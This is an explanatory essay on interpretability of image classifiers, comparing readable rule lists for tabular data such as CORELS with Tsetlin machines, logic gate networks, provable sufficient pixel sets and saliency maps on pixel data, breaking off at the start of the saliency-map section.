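# Interpretability of image classifiers when no readable rules can be written on pixels

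## Why rules that work for tables are hard to write for images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed set, such as "cat", "ship" or "pneumonia". Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a great many numerical weights that a training program has tuned on labelled examples. Nobody can tell from reading those weights why a picture got a particular label. Interpretability research tries to explain why, which matters in hospitals, among other places. By 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised at least 581 AI models for medical decisions, nearly 400 of them to help radiologists find abnormalities in scans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*.

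For some kinds of data the account can be complete, and it helps to see one such case in full before turning to pictures.

### A model that fits in four lines

Courts in the United States use statistical scores to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took up this problem with CORELS, an algorithm that learns rule lists. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies gives the prediction. From the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, CORELS learned lists like this one, which predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years ("rearrest", for short):

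1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences does not match Rule 1, because he is over 20. He matches Rule 2, so the list predicts rearrest and the remaining lines do not matter. A reader with no training can check this prediction and work out what would have changed it. At 23, with the same record, he would have matched none of the three rules. If a clerk had entered one of the two offences by mistake, correcting the file would flip the prediction, and his lawyer could show this on paper. The reader can also see that the list omits the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge knows to weigh it separately.

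The list became well known through a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula its owner keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and requires a software licence, while the rule list is free and uses only age, prior offences and optionally sex. (Her printed version of the list has ages 21 to 23 in the second rule.) The two are about equally accurate. Over ten test sets, Angelino and colleagues measured a mean of 66.5% for the rule lists and 66.0% for COMPAS, with standard deviations of almost two percentage points. Neither figure is impressive. About 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge, so always predicting "no rearrest" would be right about 54% of the time.

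The figure of 130 factors needs a correction. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, disputed it in *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which had matched COMPAS's accuracy with a simple linear predictor. The company says that the risk score has six inputs, and that most of the 137 items COMPAS collects concern a person's needs and don't affect the score. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say that the separate score for violent offences uses up to 26 of the 137. COMPAS is therefore closer in size to the rule list than Rudin's table suggests, but it is no more open. Outsiders could argue over the count for years only because they could not see the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker do not recommend using the rule list on anybody, but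 they value it because people can criticise it.

CORELS finds its list by minimising one quantity:

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each rule in a list. At λ = 0.005, the value used for the list above, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so the algorithm discards them in groups. Because the first matching rule decides, later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. The mistakes of a partial list plus the penalty for its length so far are therefore a lower bound on R for every list that begins the same way. Once that bound reaches the best R found so far, CORELS discards all of those lists. When there are none left to examine, the remaining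 list is provably the best available under this measure. On the paper's data sets, the algorithm generally found that list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

The rules CORELS produces are readable only if the conditions supplied to it are readable. It started from 13 yes-or-no features, such as "age 18 to 20", which its developers' software had combined into about 122 candidate conditions. A person could read every one of these before any learning took place, and the algorithm only had to select among them.

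### What a picture is to a computer

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue light. An 800 by 600 pixel photograph therefore has 1.44 million numbers. For each class, the simplest learned classifier multiplies every number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It picks the class with the highest total. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives a toy example of an image with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score, from other weights, is −96.8, and the classifier labels the image a dog.

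That sum is as open to inspection as the rule list, but nobody could use it as an explanation. The weight of 1.3 means that brightness at the second pixel counts towards "dog", which corresponds to no fact about dogs. The rule list can be used as an explanation because its parts are readable as well as open to inspection.

A neural network stacks many steps of this kind. Its first layer computes weighted sums of pixel values and passes each through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers for a given image are called activations. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the next layer takes weighted sums of these instead of pixels. In convolutional networks, which are very common for images, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. An early activation may therefore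 be high wherever a certain edge or patch of colour occurs, while activations in later layers depend on larger regions. The last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities.

The training program starts with random weights. It uses a loss function to measure how badly the class scores fit the known labels, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure requires an activation to match anything people have a word for.

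Li and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to write rules by hand for recognising cats, though researchers once tried to build them up from detected edges and corners. In a table of court records, "two prior offences" means the same thing in every row, but a pixel value of 231 at row 40, column 112 may be part of a cat's ear in one photograph and the snow behind the cat in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes all the pixel values, even though the cat is the same, and dimmer light lowers nearly all of them. The cat may also turn round, curl up or sit half hidden behind a sofa.

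The slides show three altered copies of a portrait. One has part of the picture covered, another is shifted by a single pixel, and the third has a colour tint. All three are the same distance from the original when compared pixel by pixel, although most people would notice the covering at once and hardly notice the shift. A logic model trained directly on pixels has to use rules such as "if pixel (40, 112) is above 200 and pixel (41, 112) is below 60, predict cat". A reader can check that such a rule applies to a given photograph, but can't explain why it should hold or expect it to still apply after the image shifts by one pixel.

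Research in this area often uses four collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The Caltech-UCSD Birds set, or CUB, has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. Its makers also recorded properties such as wing colour and bill shape for each picture, so researchers usually use it to test explanations in words.

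### Tables, raw data and two routes to an explanation

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, generalize the contrast between court records and photographs to one between tabular and raw data. In tabular data, each feature is meaningful alone, such as age or the number of past strokes. In raw data, which for them includes images, sound and text, a single pixel, bit or word is not useful by itself. Most learning methods are about equally accurate on tables, so choosing a tiny model sacrifices little accuracy, but neural networks perform better than other methods on raw data.

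The usual way to keep a model for tables simple is sparsity, which means using few features, on the grounds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An image classifier that used only three pixels would be as sparse as a short rule list, but it wouldn't help anyone understand its decisions. Rudin and colleagues conclude that a readable image model needs some other kind of restriction.

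A model is interpretable by design when its makers restrict its form so that its own computation serves as the explanation. In general, the training objective is a loss plus a penalty for whatever makes the model hard to understand, and it may also include hard constraints. The CORELS objective is the special case in which the penalty is proportional to the number of rules. For images, the restriction might be that the network must compute its class scores by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training pictures, as prototype networks do, or that separate activations must represent separate nameable properties. Rudin maintains that such restrictions need not reduce accuracy, even for images.

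A post-hoc explanation leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its behaviour afterwards. For image classifiers, the most familiar kind is the saliency map, a picture that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how. The criticism has some merit, since the maps for two different labels on the same photograph, a husky and a flute in Rudin's example, can look almost the same.

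Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations in general. An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal the model and could replace it, so the original would have been interpretable all along. Any understandable explanation of a model that is too complicated to understand must therefore differ from the model somewhere. Rudin concludes that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

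Even a stand-in model that matches another model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its variables, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a stand-in model could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never receives it.

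Rudin's argument that explanations "must be wrong" is correct for a simple model offered as a replacement for an entire complicated one, but it doesn't cover every explanation. A statement about a model can leave out nearly everything the model does and still be exactly true. For example, "Whatever you paint over the bottom half of this photograph, the prediction stays the same" can be true without reproducing the whole network. Leaving things out leads to error only when someone treats such a statement as a complete description of the model.

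The obvious reply to Rudin goes further and accepts explanations that are slightly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science has never demanded strict fidelity and that its models often contain deliberate distortions. Physicists, for example, learn about gases by treating molecules as points. In medicine, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a clinician's working understanding of a system and make the two more accurate together. Rudin's own article gives an example of a useful partial explanation. A team led by the physician John Zech found that a network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" printed on the image, which reflects the type of machine, not the state of the lungs. Rudin grants that even an "explainable" model, her term for a black box with a post-hoc explanation attached, would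 have exposed this. A bright patch over the printed word would be enough to reveal the problem, even if the rest of the computation remained unexplained.

Still, the reply shows only that a simplification *can* be useful. Treating gas molecules as points is useful because physicists know when the simplification fails, and post-hoc explanations rarely come with that knowledge. Even *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) concedes that recent results in complexity theory formally support Rudin's worry about fidelity. Each kind of explanation has to be tested separately to see whether it is good enough.

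### Three questions to put to any explanation

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model actually computed. A rule list is automatically faithful because the list is the model. For image classifiers, an explanation's faithfulness has to be checked. If a saliency map highlights a bird's wing, but covering the wing doesn't change the class scores, the map has probably misdescribed the computation.

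A part of an explanation has *shared meaning* if it stands for the same thing to the person as it does in the model. Even in a table, the two meanings can differ. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct COMPAS by counting prior charges, then learned from its maker that the score counts arrests. Images allow many more such mismatches. For example, a classifier's makers may label an internal score "red wing" when it also rises for a brown bird in front of red berries.

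*Verifiability* is whether an explanation lets a person establish that the prediction is right or wrong. The rule list does rather badly here, because a reader can confirm the man's age, his record and every step of the logic, and the prediction will still be wrong about one time in three, with no sign in the list of which time. A photograph of a cat needs no explanation, because anybody can look at it and check the label. Rudin and colleagues accept that interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can check the output directly, as when a program outlines the chambers of a heart. Pictures are harder when the viewer cannot simply see the right label. A map may correctly show which shadow on an X-ray raised the pneumonia score, but the doctor still has to find out whether the shadow is pneumonia. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations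 of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the same is true of science in general, where a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it can together suggest a hypothesis about the world, but confirming it takes evidence from outside the model.

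## Logical rules written directly on pixels

A training program can find good logical rules on pixels, although nobody can write them by hand. Several research groups have built image classifiers that consist only of logical conditions on pixel values, and these are almost as accurate as neural networks on simple pictures. Other researchers keep the neural network, derive a logical rule for one prediction at a time, and prove that the rule holds. It remains to be seen how much a person can learn from such rules.

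### Classifiers that consist of AND-rules

The Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo of the University of Agder in Norway introduced in 2018, takes a row of 1s and 0s as input and applies rules called clauses. A clause joins conditions with AND. Each condition, called a literal, requires one input to be 1 or to be 0. Every class has its own clauses. Half of them each add one vote to the class's total when all their conditions hold, and the other half each subtract one. The machine predicts the class with the highest total.

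*The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2. The clause "x1 and not x2" votes for the class, and the clause "x1 and x2" votes against it. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, only the clause in favour matches, so the total is 1 and the machine predicts the class. Every matching clause counts towards the total, unlike in the rearrest list of the previous section, where the first matching rule settled the prediction. A person who has read only one clause therefore knows about one vote, but not necessarily what the machine will predict.

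To apply this to handwritten digits, Granmo and colleagues turned each grey pixel into a bit, which is 1 if the pixel's brightness passes a threshold that depends on the pixels around it. A window of 10 by 10 pixels then slides across the 28 by 28 picture one pixel at a time, yielding 361 patches. The machine receives each patch as 100 bits, plus extra bits for its position. A clause matches the picture if at least one patch meets all its conditions. It can therefore express "somewhere in the upper left there is a patch where these bits are 1 and those are 0". Unlike a rule with fixed coordinates, a clause may still match when the digit moves by a pixel.

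Training decides which conditions go into each clause. The program keeps a counter for every possible condition in every clause, and the clause includes a condition while its counter is above the midpoint. When a clause that votes for "7" matches a picture of a 7, the program raises the counters of conditions that hold in the matching patch, which makes the clause more specific. Occasionally it also lowers the counters of conditions that fail there, so that the clause does not fill up with details found only in single pictures. When the clause wrongly matches a 4, the program raises the counters of conditions that fail in that patch. Once one of these conditions enters the clause, the clause no longer matches the patch.

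People can understand the rules learned on some artificial tasks because the tasks themselves are about bits. In one such task, the pictures are 4 by 4 grids of bits, and the label depends only on the 2 by 2 block in the upper right corner, where a diagonal line means class 1 and a horizontal or vertical line means class 0. Granmo and colleagues inverted 40% of the training labels, and the machine still reached a mean accuracy of 99.99%. In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) report that their software recovered the rule "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1" from equally noisy labels on a similar task without pictures.

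On MNIST, the convolutional Tsetlin machine's accuracy averaged 99.33% late in training and peaked at 99.4%. The strongest neural network in the same comparison, which combined two designs, reached 99.60%, or about 27 more correct images than the Tsetlin machine's average on a test set of 10,000. The Tsetlin machine needed 8,000 clauses per class for this, or 80,000 in all. With 250 per class, it still reached 98.82% but had 2,500 rules in total, which is still a long list.

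Granmo and colleagues print ten of the clauses as grids of ones, zeros and asterisks, where an asterisk means that either value matches. Four of them belong to the digit 0, one for each corner of the picture, and together they trace something like the outline of a zero. But Granmo and colleagues picked these ten from 80,000 as illustrations, and a picture of a zero gets its label from the sum of all the clauses that match it.

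### Colour photographs take far more rules

A colour pixel needs more than one bit. *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo, 2024) describes a common solution, the thermometer encoding. It compares each of the pixel's three colour values with evenly spaced thresholds and records a yes or a no for each threshold. With eight thresholds per colour, a pixel becomes 24 yes/no values, and a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 24,576. A condition in a clause might then be "at this place in the patch, the green value is above 140".

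Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, trained such a machine on CIFAR-10 with patches of 3 by 3 pixels and 2,000 clauses for each of the ten classes. To keep the clauses short, they set a budget of 64 literals per clause. The size of the model follows by multiplication:

10 classes × 2,000 clauses × 64 literals = 1,280,000 literals

The total of 1.28 million literals is a nominal ceiling. Many clauses may use fewer literals than their budget, and some may use more, because Tsetlin software can treat the budget as soft. Thambawita and colleagues explain that their program lets a clause exceed the budget and then pushes it back. For comparison, the rearrest list has five conditions. Reading all 1.28 million literals at one per second would take almost fifteen days without a break, and the model classifies about 65% of the test pictures correctly.

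Helin and colleagues explain the machine's predictions by counting the clauses' votes rather than quoting the clauses. For one photograph of a ship, the largest numbers of matching clauses voted against the animal classes, while "ship" and "automobile" both ended with high totals. The votes excluded animals but hardly separated a ship from a car. Helin and colleagues converted such totals into a score between 0 and 1, and the machine was right on 93.2% of the 1,231 test pictures that scored at least 0.6. But an ordinary neural network also produces class scores to which people can apply a threshold, and using such scores doesn't require reading any clauses.

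Higher accuracy requires more clauses. Grønningsæter and colleagues combined 22 Tsetlin machines that received the pictures in different forms, some as colour thresholds and others as maps of edges or summaries of edge directions. With 64,000 clauses per machine, the composite labelled 82.8% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 75.4% for the best single machine. The composite has at least 1.4 million clauses, each of which may contain many literals. With 2,000 clauses per machine, accuracy was still 79.5%, so about 97% of the clauses add only 3.3 percentage points. Large neural networks label more than 99% of the same pictures correctly.

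Logic gate networks stack the logic in layers. Each node takes two bits and applies one of the sixteen possible logical functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR or XOR. During training, each node uses a weighted mixture of all sixteen, so that the training program can adjust the weights gradually. After training, the node keeps only the function with the largest weight. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. The goal was speed, since computer chips execute logic gates directly. Stacking makes the logic harder to read. A gate in a late layer combines two bits that each result from a long chain of gates, so even a single gate may have no short description in terms of pixels.

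Length is only one reason that rules on pixels are hard to read. Thambawita and colleagues call a trained Tsetlin machine "a readable rule set", which is fair when the data is a table. Their software can use the table's column names in the rules, so that a condition reads "worst_perimeter>=105.9" instead of referring to input number 37. A specialist can look up that measurement and argue about it. Pixels have no such names, so a clause with only three pixel conditions would have the same problem as one with 64.

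### Clauses drawn as pictures

One way to deal with the missing names is to draw the conditions. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) accept that single clauses can't explain a prediction, because clauses work only in combination. Their method finds the patches that match each clause that voted for a class, and draws the clause's conditions on the image there, in red where the clause requires a 1 and in blue where it requires a 0. The explanation is the sum of all these conditions, weighted by each clause's voting weight.

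Shende and colleagues tried this on MNIST, where a machine reached 98.5% accuracy, and on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". For seven of these labels, a machine with 25,000 clauses was right 86.50% of the time, against 88.82% for ResNet50, a standard neural network. The drawings for single faces show recognisable features in colour and look sharper than the neural network's blurred heat map.

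The method can also draw a picture of a whole class, but only approximately, because a clause may match anywhere within a range of positions and so has no single place in the picture. Shende and colleagues therefore record during training where each clause matches most often and spread its conditions over those places. The pictures for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" are very similar because the two labels share most of their patterns. Without the pictures, a user might assume that the machine uses different evidence for each label.

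Adding up the conditions, however, loses the ANDs between them. Suppose one machine has the clauses "A and B" and "C and D", another has "A and C" and "B and D", and all the clauses have equal weight. When all four conditions hold, both machines produce the same drawing, with A, B, C and D equally bright. If the picture changes so that only A and B hold, the first machine has one vote left and the second has none. The drawing doesn't show this difference, which a logical model is meant to make exact. It also leaves out the clauses that voted against the class. The result is a saliency map, with a score for each pixel, and it needs the same tests as any other saliency map. Shende and colleagues report no experiment in which people used the drawings to predict the machine's behaviour or to catch its mistakes.

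### A rule for a single prediction

Even when a model is far too long to read, one of its predictions may have a short justification. Take a picture and the label that a classifier gives it. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier gives the same label to every picture that agrees with the original on those pixels, however the other pixels vary within a stated range. In symbols, for a classifier f, a picture x and a range ε, the set S is sufficient when

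f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that equals x on S and differs from x by at most ε at each other pixel.

The range may also be unlimited, so the other pixels can take any value. The set of all pixels is always sufficient but uninformative, so researchers look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if they remove any pixel. Logicians call the corresponding rule a prime implicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, call it an abductive explanation, because abduction is reasoning from an outcome back to conditions that would account for it. The earlier example of painting over the bottom half of a photograph amounts to a claim that the top half is sufficient.

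A single artificial neuron is small enough to show how this works. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use one with three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 exactly when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Three inputs allow only eight cases:

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
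| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The neuron outputs 1 if C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or if all three are 1. As a formula, this is (not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B). It is true when at least two of these three conditions hold: A is 1, B is 1, C is 0. The formula has no decimal weights, but it gives the right output in all eight cases.

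Now suppose the input is A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, for which the output is 1. Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal sufficient set with a program that starts with all the inputs fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the program checks whether any setting of the released inputs could change the output, and if so, it fixes the latest input again before moving on.

1. Release A. With B = 1 and C = 0 the sum is 0.95 or 2.10, so the output stays 1, and A remains free.
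2. Release B as well. With only C = 0 fixed, A and B could both be 0, which gives a sum of 0 and an output of 0. B goes back into the set.
3. Release C, with A still free. With only B = 1 fixed, A could be 0 and C could be 1, which gives −0.10. C goes back too.

The result is the rule "if B is 1 and C is 0, the output is 1". If the program had started with C, it would have dropped C and kept A and B, and the rule would have been "if A is 1 and B is 1, the output is 1". Both rules are true and minimal, and there is no reason in the neuron's arithmetic to prefer either as the explanation.

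### Three white pixels that guarantee a zero

Shi and colleagues did this for a small but complete image classifier. They trained a convolutional network to tell 0 from 1 in scans of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels and reduced to pure black and white. The network slides a 3 by 3 filter over the picture and a 2 by 2 filter over the result, then combines the remaining values in one output neuron. After training, they replaced the smooth functions inside the neurons with step functions, so that every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and has a logical formula like the one above. They then combined the formulas into a single logical circuit for the network, which labelled 98.74% of the test pictures correctly.

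A circuit of this kind can still be very hard to analyse, since 256 black-or-white pixels allow 2²⁵⁶ different pictures. Shi and colleagues therefore used a program to rewrite the circuit as a sentential decision diagram, a restricted form that lets a computer answer many questions without checking every picture. Like the circuit, the diagram was too large for a person to read, with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, but a program can search it for the shortest sufficient set of any picture, with no limit on how the other pixels vary.

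For one correctly labelled 0, the shortest set was three white pixels. As long as those three stay white, the network outputs "0" whatever the values of the other 253. For a correctly labelled 1, the set was black patches to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

The rule "if these three pixels are white, the digit is 0" is shorter than the rearrest list, and it is certain to hold for the network's output. Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels white and filled in the rest so that the picture looked like a 1. The network labeled it 0, as the proof guaranteed. They also made a picture that looks like a 0 and gets the label 1. They report similar results for other pairs of digits, and conclude that the network has not learned "the conceptual differences" between the two digits, only which pixels best separate the training pictures.

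Researchers in this field commonly treat a smaller sufficient set as a better explanation. With an unlimited range, the three-pixel case suggests nearly the opposite. Anyone can draw a 1 around three white pixels, so a classifier that guarantees "0" from those pixels alone must get some of these drawings wrong. The short rule therefore helps an engineer looking for faults, but it does not tell a user why this particular 0 is a 0.

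The diagram also let Shi and colleagues study the network as a whole. For most pixels, turning the pixel white could change the label in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Some pixels, including a block near the middle of the picture, never affected the label. The researchers then trained two networks of the same design to tell 1 from 2, starting from different random weights. The networks' test accuracies were close, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but the number of pixel flips needed to change the label differed much more. Averaged over all possible pictures, it was 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other. On test pictures the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, and for some of these pictures a single flip was enough.

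### What a proof costs

Exact conversion into a diagram works only for small networks, and even a single neuron with 256 inputs can be too large. When Shi and colleagues kept five digits of precision in the weights of such a neuron, all ten of their attempts ran out of memory. With two digits, the conversion succeeded, and the neuron still distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.6% accuracy.

Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the conversion by describing the network as a set of equations and inequalities. A general-purpose solver then either finds a change to the free pixels that alters the label or proves that there is none. Their MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and told apart two digits, such as 1 and 3. Finding one minimal set took about 53 seconds on average, and the average set contained 63.92% of the picture, or about 500 of 784 pixels. They could not find a smallest possible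 set for any picture within an hour.

Free pixels make it slow to check a candidate set. Many neurons replace negative sums with zero, so if the free pixels can make a neuron's sum positive or negative, the solver may have to consider both cases, and k such neurons give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Checking one candidate set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The pixel-dropping procedure needs one check per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST picture. Finding the smallest set is harder still, because the result depends on the order in which pixels are dropped, and the number of checks can itself grow exponentially.

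Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, reduce the computation by limiting how far the free pixels may vary. Their program measures how much the class score changes when each pixel is altered alone, then tries to free the pixels that affect it least first. On MNIST, with each free pixel allowed to vary by 5%, this left an average of 180.6 pixels in the set, compared with 294.2 for a random order. Each explanation took nearly three minutes. On a collection of German traffic signs, with a range of 0.5%, the sets averaged 357 pixels and took about 14 minutes each.

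The size of a minimal sufficient set means little without the range. For one picture of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel was irrelevant at a range of 1%. No change that small could alter the label, so the set was empty. As they widened the range, more pixels had to stay fixed. Which pixels matter therefore depends on the range, and the picture gives no basis for choosing one.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for individual checks by running them on simplified networks. Its toy example has three inputs with the values 0, 1 and 1, and two classes that score 15 and 46. To test whether the last two inputs are sufficient, the program fixes them and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then takes a value between 3 and 5. The program passes such intervals forward through the network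 and obtains 15 to 22 for one class and 46 to 55 for the other. Since these intervals don't overlap, this one calculation shows that the label stays the same for all of the infinitely many values the first input can take between 0 and 1.

Bassan and colleagues then merge neurons that behave similarly and widen their intervals to cover the error. In the merged toy network, one score lies between 12 and 28 and the other between 31 and 59. These intervals still don't overlap, so the guarantee also holds for the original network. When only the last input is fixed, the intervals are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, but the merging may be the cause, so this doesn't show whether the last input alone is sufficient. The program then splits some of the merged neurons and gets 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These intervals don't overlap, which proves that the last input alone is sufficient. In real networks,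 the program starts with 10% of the neurons and adds more only where necessary.

| Picture collection | Pixels in the picture | Mean size of the set at the time limit | Time limit | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 204 | 100 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 308 | 1,000 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 231 | 10,000 s | 10,235 s |

Without the merging, the same procedure took about 1.5 to just over 2 times as long, and its sets at the time limit were much larger, at 409, 449 and 502 pixels. Merging helps substantially, but a traffic sign still takes nearly three hours. The networks were also small by current standards. The one for traffic signs had two convolutional layers and 84.8% accuracy. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to benefit as the tools improve.

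The guarantees cover very little variation. Free pixels could change by 0.01 for MNIST and the traffic signs, but only by 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 network was not robust to larger changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is about 0.004, four times the change allowed for CIFAR-10. The proof for a CIFAR-10 picture would then cover infinitely many inputs, but the original would be the only one that could be saved in such a file.

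### Cheaper rules and how often they fail

Faster methods give up the proof. Anchors, for example, cuts a picture into segments and looks for a few of them that nearly always keep the label the same while it replaces the rest at random. SIS, short for "sufficient input subsets", also searches for a small set of pixels that supports the prediction without proving that it does. Bassan and colleagues checked the results of both on 100 pictures from each collection:

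| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% sufficient | 3% sufficient | 17% sufficient |
| SIS | 22% sufficient | 0% sufficient | 6% sufficient |

Anchors took about a second or less per picture. SIS took minutes, and on MNIST it was slower than the provable method, even though SIS provides no guarantee.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Anchors, which is meant to ensure only that the label *almost* always stays the same. A set of segments that fails for one picture in a million is not sufficient, but most users would not mind. However, Wu and colleagues found failures without searching for the worst case. They kept the segments that Anchors had selected and replaced the background with other pictures from the same collection. Over 1,000 replacements per explanation, the label never changed for 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and only 15 of 100 traffic-sign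 explanations. In one case, when the selected segments of a "keep right" sign appeared on a new background, the network labelled the picture "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

The proof has an obvious advantage here. Highlighting the arrow of the "keep right" sign gives an explanation that is easy to understand but wrong about the network. People who see it will probably accept it at once, because they would look at the arrow themselves.

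### Reading a rule that is certainly true

Provable sets have the opposite problem. When Ignatiev and colleagues ran their procedure from the top left corner of the picture to the bottom right, it released the upper pixels and kept the lower ones, because it had already released too many others by the time it reached them. They call the result logically correct but concede that it may not satisfy some users, as it gives no "reasonable hint" of why the picture has its label. The sets looked more sensible when the procedure first released the pixels far from the centre, or the dark ones. The network and the strength of the proof were the same in each case, and the researchers changed only the order, which they chose to suit human viewers.

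The most promising aid to reading these sets is the counterexamples that the procedure produces as a by-product. The program keeps a pixel when it finds a change that would alter the label, so Wu and colleagues get a counterexample for each pixel in the set without extra computation. For a handwritten 1, they could mark each pixel in the set with the label that the network gave its counterexample, such as 8, 5 or 2. The counterexamples also explain why the sets contain so much empty background. A dark pixel beside the stroke may matter because brightening it, together with changes to the free pixels, would make this network label the 1 as an 8. That is close to a reason a person might give, that the digit isn't an 8 because there is no ink in that spot.

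This kind of explanation works for a handwritten digit because readers know what an 8 looks like and can see where its ink would go. For a set of 308 pixels in a photograph of a frog, a person would have 308 slightly altered photographs, perhaps with labels such as "deer" and "truck", and would not know what the network had found in any of them. A longer list of true statements about pixels does not help. Researchers have since applied the same logic to other building blocks, such as stored image parts and named concepts, where each condition may mean something to a person.

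The proof also does not show whether the label is right. Wu and colleagues' program explains the network's prediction whether or not it is correct, so a misread digit gets a sufficient set with as strong a guarantee as a correctly read one. In the case of the redrawn zero, the three white pixels still guarantee the label "0", and a person can see that the label is wrong only by looking at the 1 in the picture.

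## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map gives each pixel a score, called an attribution, for the prediction of one class, whereas a sufficient pixel set only sorts pixels into fixed and free ones. Programs usually display the scores as colours over the picture. Saliency maps come with no proof, but the fastest methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so they work on classifiers far too large for the solvers in the previous section.

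Some programs calculate how steeply the class score rises or falls with each pixel. Others use the activations of a late layer, or hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. All of them leave some settings to the user, and these can change the map a good deal.

### Slopes of the class score

Write S_c(x) for the score that a network gives class c on picture x. The simplest map is the gradient of this score:

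M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

It contains one number for each colour value in the picture, which measures how fast the score would change if that value rose slightly.

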